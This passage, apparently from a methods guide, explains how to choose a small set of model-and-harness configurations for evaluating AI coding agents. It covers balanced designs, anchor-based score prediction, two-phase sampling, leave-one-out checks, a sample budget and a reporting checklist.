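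The 18 configurations are balanced. Each version of a component appears in six of them, and each combination of versions from two different components appears in two. Every system prompt therefore appears equally often with every tool interface, so differences between the interfaces cancel out when an evaluator compares the average scores of the three prompts.

Only some sizes allow this balance. With L versions of each component and every pair appearing λ times, the number of harnesses is:

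N = λL²

For three versions, N must be 9, 18, 27 and so on. A design with M components must also satisfy the Rao bound:

N ≥ 1 + M(L − 1)

With five components, N must be at least 11. That rules out nine, so 18 is the smallest size that meets both conditions.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the balance was useful by training a small Qwen model in different sets of harnesses. On one benchmark, the model scored 52.8% in unfamiliar harnesses after training in the balanced 18, and 47.9% after training in 18 random ones. Training in all 243 for the same number of steps also did worse than training in the balanced set. These results show that a small, well-chosen set of harnesses can be more useful than a large one for training, though they don't test this for evaluation.

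The design has two weaknesses for an evaluator. It requires combining components freely, which is possible with a modifiable harness but not with a group of finished products. For example, nobody can freely combine Claude Code's context management with Codex's tools. The design also assumes that components mostly act independently. With five components and three versions of each, 40 quantities describe how pairs of components interact, and 18 average scores are far too few to determine them.

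Baltes and Treude plan an experiment that can measure those pairwise interactions. They will add five features to Pi that can each be turned on or off, including a to-do list and a permission check. They will run 16 of the 32 combinations, which is just enough to estimate an overall average, five separate effects and ten pairwise interactions if interactions among three or more features are negligible. They will repeat the experiment with one open-weight and one commercial model.

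### Predicting a pairing from an anchor

An anchor design also gives a rough prediction for pairings that nobody has run. It assumes that a harness adds or subtracts the same number of points for every model:

predicted score = model's score in the anchor harness + anchor model's score in the other harness − anchor score

We can test this on Yao and colleagues' full grid, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode, which scored 71.0, as the anchor. GLM-5.3 scored 70.3 in OpenCode and Sol scored 71.6 in Claude Code, so the predicted score for GLM in Claude Code is 70.3 + 71.6 − 71.0 = 70.9.

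| Pairing | Predicted | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | 70.9 | 68.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw | 71.1 | 64.3 | −6.8 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 70.1 | 60.0 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in Nanobot | 60.6 | 34.3 | −26.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in Goose | 65.6 | 25.9 | −39.7 |

The table includes the three largest errors. The prediction is within 5 points for 48 of the 54 pairings in the grid that share neither a model nor a harness with the anchor, and the median error is 2.0 points. Noise alone could produce errors of that size, because each comparison uses four scores from single runs.

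However, the anchor contributes little to this accuracy. Predicting that each model will score the same in every harness as it does in OpenCode gives an average error of 3.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the anchor method. The anchor adjustment helps for Nanobot, which lowers most models' scores. For the other five harnesses, it makes the predictions slightly worse, because Sol's scores there differ from its OpenCode score by only 0.2 to 2.1 points, and much of that is probably noise. An evaluator should adjust for a harness only if the harness clearly changes the anchor's score.

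The choice of anchor can also bias every prediction in the same direction. Nine of the 14 pairings in AlphaEval form an anchor design around Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which leaves five to test its predictions. All five predictions were too low, by 2 to 19 points. For example, the predicted score for GPT-5.2 in Codex was 28.5, but Lu and colleagues observed 47.6. Opus scores 11 points lower in Codex than in its own maker's harness, and the formula wrongly subtracts the same 11 points from the score of GPT-5.2, whose maker also makes Codex. A neutral harness is therefore a safer anchor than a native pairing.

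These predictions can help an evaluator decide what to test next, but they can't replace a test. The formula is least accurate for exceptional pairings, which are the ones that would change a conclusion.

### Testing a costly configuration on some of the tasks

An evaluator can save money by running a cheap configuration on all tasks and an expensive one on a random subset. Statisticians call this two-phase or double sampling. The textbook chapter *Chapter 11 Two-phase random sampling* describes the usual case, in which a researcher takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a random part of it.

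Suppose the cheap configuration passes 50% of all 500 tasks. On a random 100 of them, it passes 54% and the costly configuration passes 70%. The 100 tasks seem to be slightly easier than the rest, so 70% is probably a little too high. Regression estimates how strongly the two configurations' results move together, and the evaluator uses its slope to correct the score:

adjusted score = costly score on the subset + slope × (cheap score on all tasks − cheap score on the subset)

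With a slope of 0.55, the adjusted score is 70 + 0.55 × (50 − 54) = 67.8%.

The method doesn't assume that the two configurations have similar scores. It needs only the subset to be random and the results to be correlated. If ρ is the correlation between their results on the same tasks, n is the number of costly tasks and N is the number of cheap ones, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the costly score by:

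1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)

This follows from a formula in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which addresses the same problem for costly human reviewers and cheap AI ones. With ρ = 0.6, n = 100 and N = 500, the result is 1 − 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.71. The 100 costly tasks then give as precise an estimate as about 140 would without the adjustment. Even with unlimited cheap tasks, they would be equivalent to only about 156.

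The slope should come from the data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which uses simulated survey answers to supplement real ones, shows that in theory the best slope can't make an estimate less precise. But a fixed slope of 1, which adds the whole gap between the cheap scores, makes the estimate less precise if the two configurations' results are equally spread out and their correlation is below 0.5.

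The savings are modest at the prices in the earlier 40-call example. Running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 500 tasks would cost about $36 and replace 40 extra Claude Opus 5.5 tasks that would cost about $50. The method is more attractive when the evaluator needs the cheap runs anyway.

A correlation of 0.6 may also be too high. If the cheap configuration passes 45% of tasks and the costly one passes 80%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.45, even if the costly one solves everything that the cheap one does. At 0.45, running the costly configuration on 100 tasks gives about the same precision as running it on 120 without this method. Evaluators should estimate the correlation in a pilot before relying on the method.

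They can also choose the costly tasks in several waves, using earlier results to set each remaining task's chance of entering the next wave, as *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes. Every task must keep some chance of selection, and the analysis has to weight the results to account for those chances. For a few hundred tasks, a simple random subset is easier to get right.

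Two-phase testing is much less useful for measuring the effect of a change. The evaluator would need to predict which tasks the change will help in the costly configuration, but many outcomes that flip with a change would also flip in a rerun without it. The task-by-task effects in two configurations are therefore likely to be only weakly correlated.

### Leaving one configuration out

A chosen set is useful only if its results predict those of configurations outside it. The evaluator can check this by holding out one configuration at a time, as Aggarwal and colleagues did when choosing a smaller set of tasks for testing computer-use agents.

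They chose a subset of tasks using the results of all but one agent, then compared that agent's score on the subset with its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this for every agent. The final subset was the smallest for which the estimated ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true one. The correlation also had to stay that high with one task fewer and one task more, so that a size wouldn't pass by chance.

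On the OSWorld benchmark, this reduced 295 tasks to 50 and cut the agents' total running time by about 85%. The estimated scores were off by an average of 2.2 points with 50 tasks, but by 4.4 with 49 and 4.2 with 51, so it is more realistic to expect an error of about 4 points. On a harder benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, the method could remove only 11 of 63 tasks.

The same idea works for choosing configurations:

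1. Run all the candidates, perhaps eight, on the same few dozen tasks.
2. Hide one candidate and choose a small set from the others.
3. Use the set to predict the hidden candidate's score, or the effect of a change on it, and record the error.
4. Repeat until every candidate has been hidden once.
5. Try sets of different sizes. Choose the smallest one whose errors are tolerable, and check that the next size up gives similar errors.

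The evaluator should look at the largest error as well as the average. A pilot this small will reveal only large errors, but those are the ones that would make the set misleading.

Yao and colleagues' results illustrate how to choose a shared harness. If we hide each of the ten models in turn and pick the harness with the best average for the other nine, we get OpenCode every time. OpenCode is never more than 2.6 points below the hidden model's best harness, so it is a reasonable default on these tasks. However, we could not have predicted from the other nine models' results how badly Qwen3.8-27B does in Goose.

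The check can become meaningless if an evaluator repeats it while adjusting the selection method. Aggarwal and colleagues let a coding agent try 34 ways of selecting tasks, judged by six models' results. The error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. An evaluator who tries many possible sets should keep one configuration out of the selection process and use it only for a final test.

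### A set of three to five configurations

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new code-search tool helps coding agents in general. The team has 150 tasks and will run each configuration on every task twice with the tool and twice without it, for 600 attempts per configuration. The costs below use the prices from the 40-call example and assume that GPT-6.1 Sol costs as much as Opus.

| Order | Configuration | Why include it | Cost |
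|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | The anchor: a strong model in a neutral harness with public code | $744 |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | Changes only the model, and both parts are open | $44 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Changes only the harness, and tests a widely used product | $744 |
| 4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code | Completes the cross | $44 |
| 5 | GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex CLI | Tests the conclusion on another company's model and harness | $744 |

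The first three configurations cost about $1,530 and form an anchor design. Adding the fourth costs only $44 more, so the team has little reason to stop at three unless connecting DeepSeek to Claude Code is difficult. All five cost about $2,320. Harnesses can differ severalfold in cost, so the team should measure each configuration's cost in a pilot and keep about a quarter of the budget in reserve.

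The fifth configuration shares nothing with the other four, so it can't help explain a difference. It tests the conclusion from those four, and the team should write down what effect it expects before running it. If the tool raises scores by several points in the first four configurations and not at all in Codex, the team shouldn't say that the tool helps coding agents in general.

At the rerun rates in the earlier planning table, this design can detect an effect of about 6 points in a single configuration, or an average effect of about 3 points across the first four. Two configurations' effects would have to differ by about 9 points for the design to detect the difference. The set can therefore show whether the tool is broadly useful, but it can't rank configurations by how much they benefit.

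This set suits claims about agents in general, and other kinds of claims need the configurations described earlier. If the change is to something outsiders can't modify in Claude Code, such as its built-in tools, a second open harness such as Pi can replace Claude Code.

The team can test whether it needs another configuration by leaving out each one in turn and checking whether its decision changes. Suppose the tool's effects in the first four configurations are +6, +5, +4 and −1 points, for an average of 3.5. Leaving out one at a time gives averages from 2.7 to 5.0. If the team will adopt the tool for any average gain above 2 points, the decision never changes and four configurations are enough. If it requires an average gain of at least 3 points, leaving out the +6 configuration reverses the decision, so the team should add another.

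The team should first rerun the configuration with the most surprising result and check its setup, which takes less work than adding a new configuration. The new configuration should then share either its model or its harness with the surprising one. For example, if DeepSeek in Claude Code produced the −1, testing a second open-weight model in Claude Code would show whether the problem is specific to DeepSeek. The team should also report the −1 separately, since people who use that pairing need to know about it whatever the average is.

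Each added configuration helps less than the last. In the earlier example of a change whose effect varied across configurations, going from four to six would lower the standard error only from 2.0 points to 1.6. Beyond five, a team will usually learn more from a configuration that differs in some new way than from another similar one.

### What to report

Baltes and Treude asked 21 questions about how each experiment in their survey reported its setup and results. The table lists ten things that every evaluation of this kind should report, with the share of experiments that reported each one.

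| What to report | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every harness | 5% |
| Dates of the runs | 2% |
| Tools the model could call | 24% |
| Enough detail to recreate the user-added settings | 32% |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | 25% |
| Who, if anyone, answered the agent's questions | 8% |
| How much repeated runs varied | 29% |
| Input and output tokens, separately | 9% |
| Checks for tasks whose answers the model might already know | 15% |
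| Logs of every attempt | 10% |

A report on a small set also needs to explain the choice of configurations:

- the claim, and the reason for including each configuration
- the candidates that the evaluator considered and left out, including any dropped after a pilot
- the exact model versions and, for hosted open-weight models, the host
- every departure from a product's default settings
- the result for each configuration as well as the average
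- which predictions and decision rules the evaluator wrote down before seeing the results
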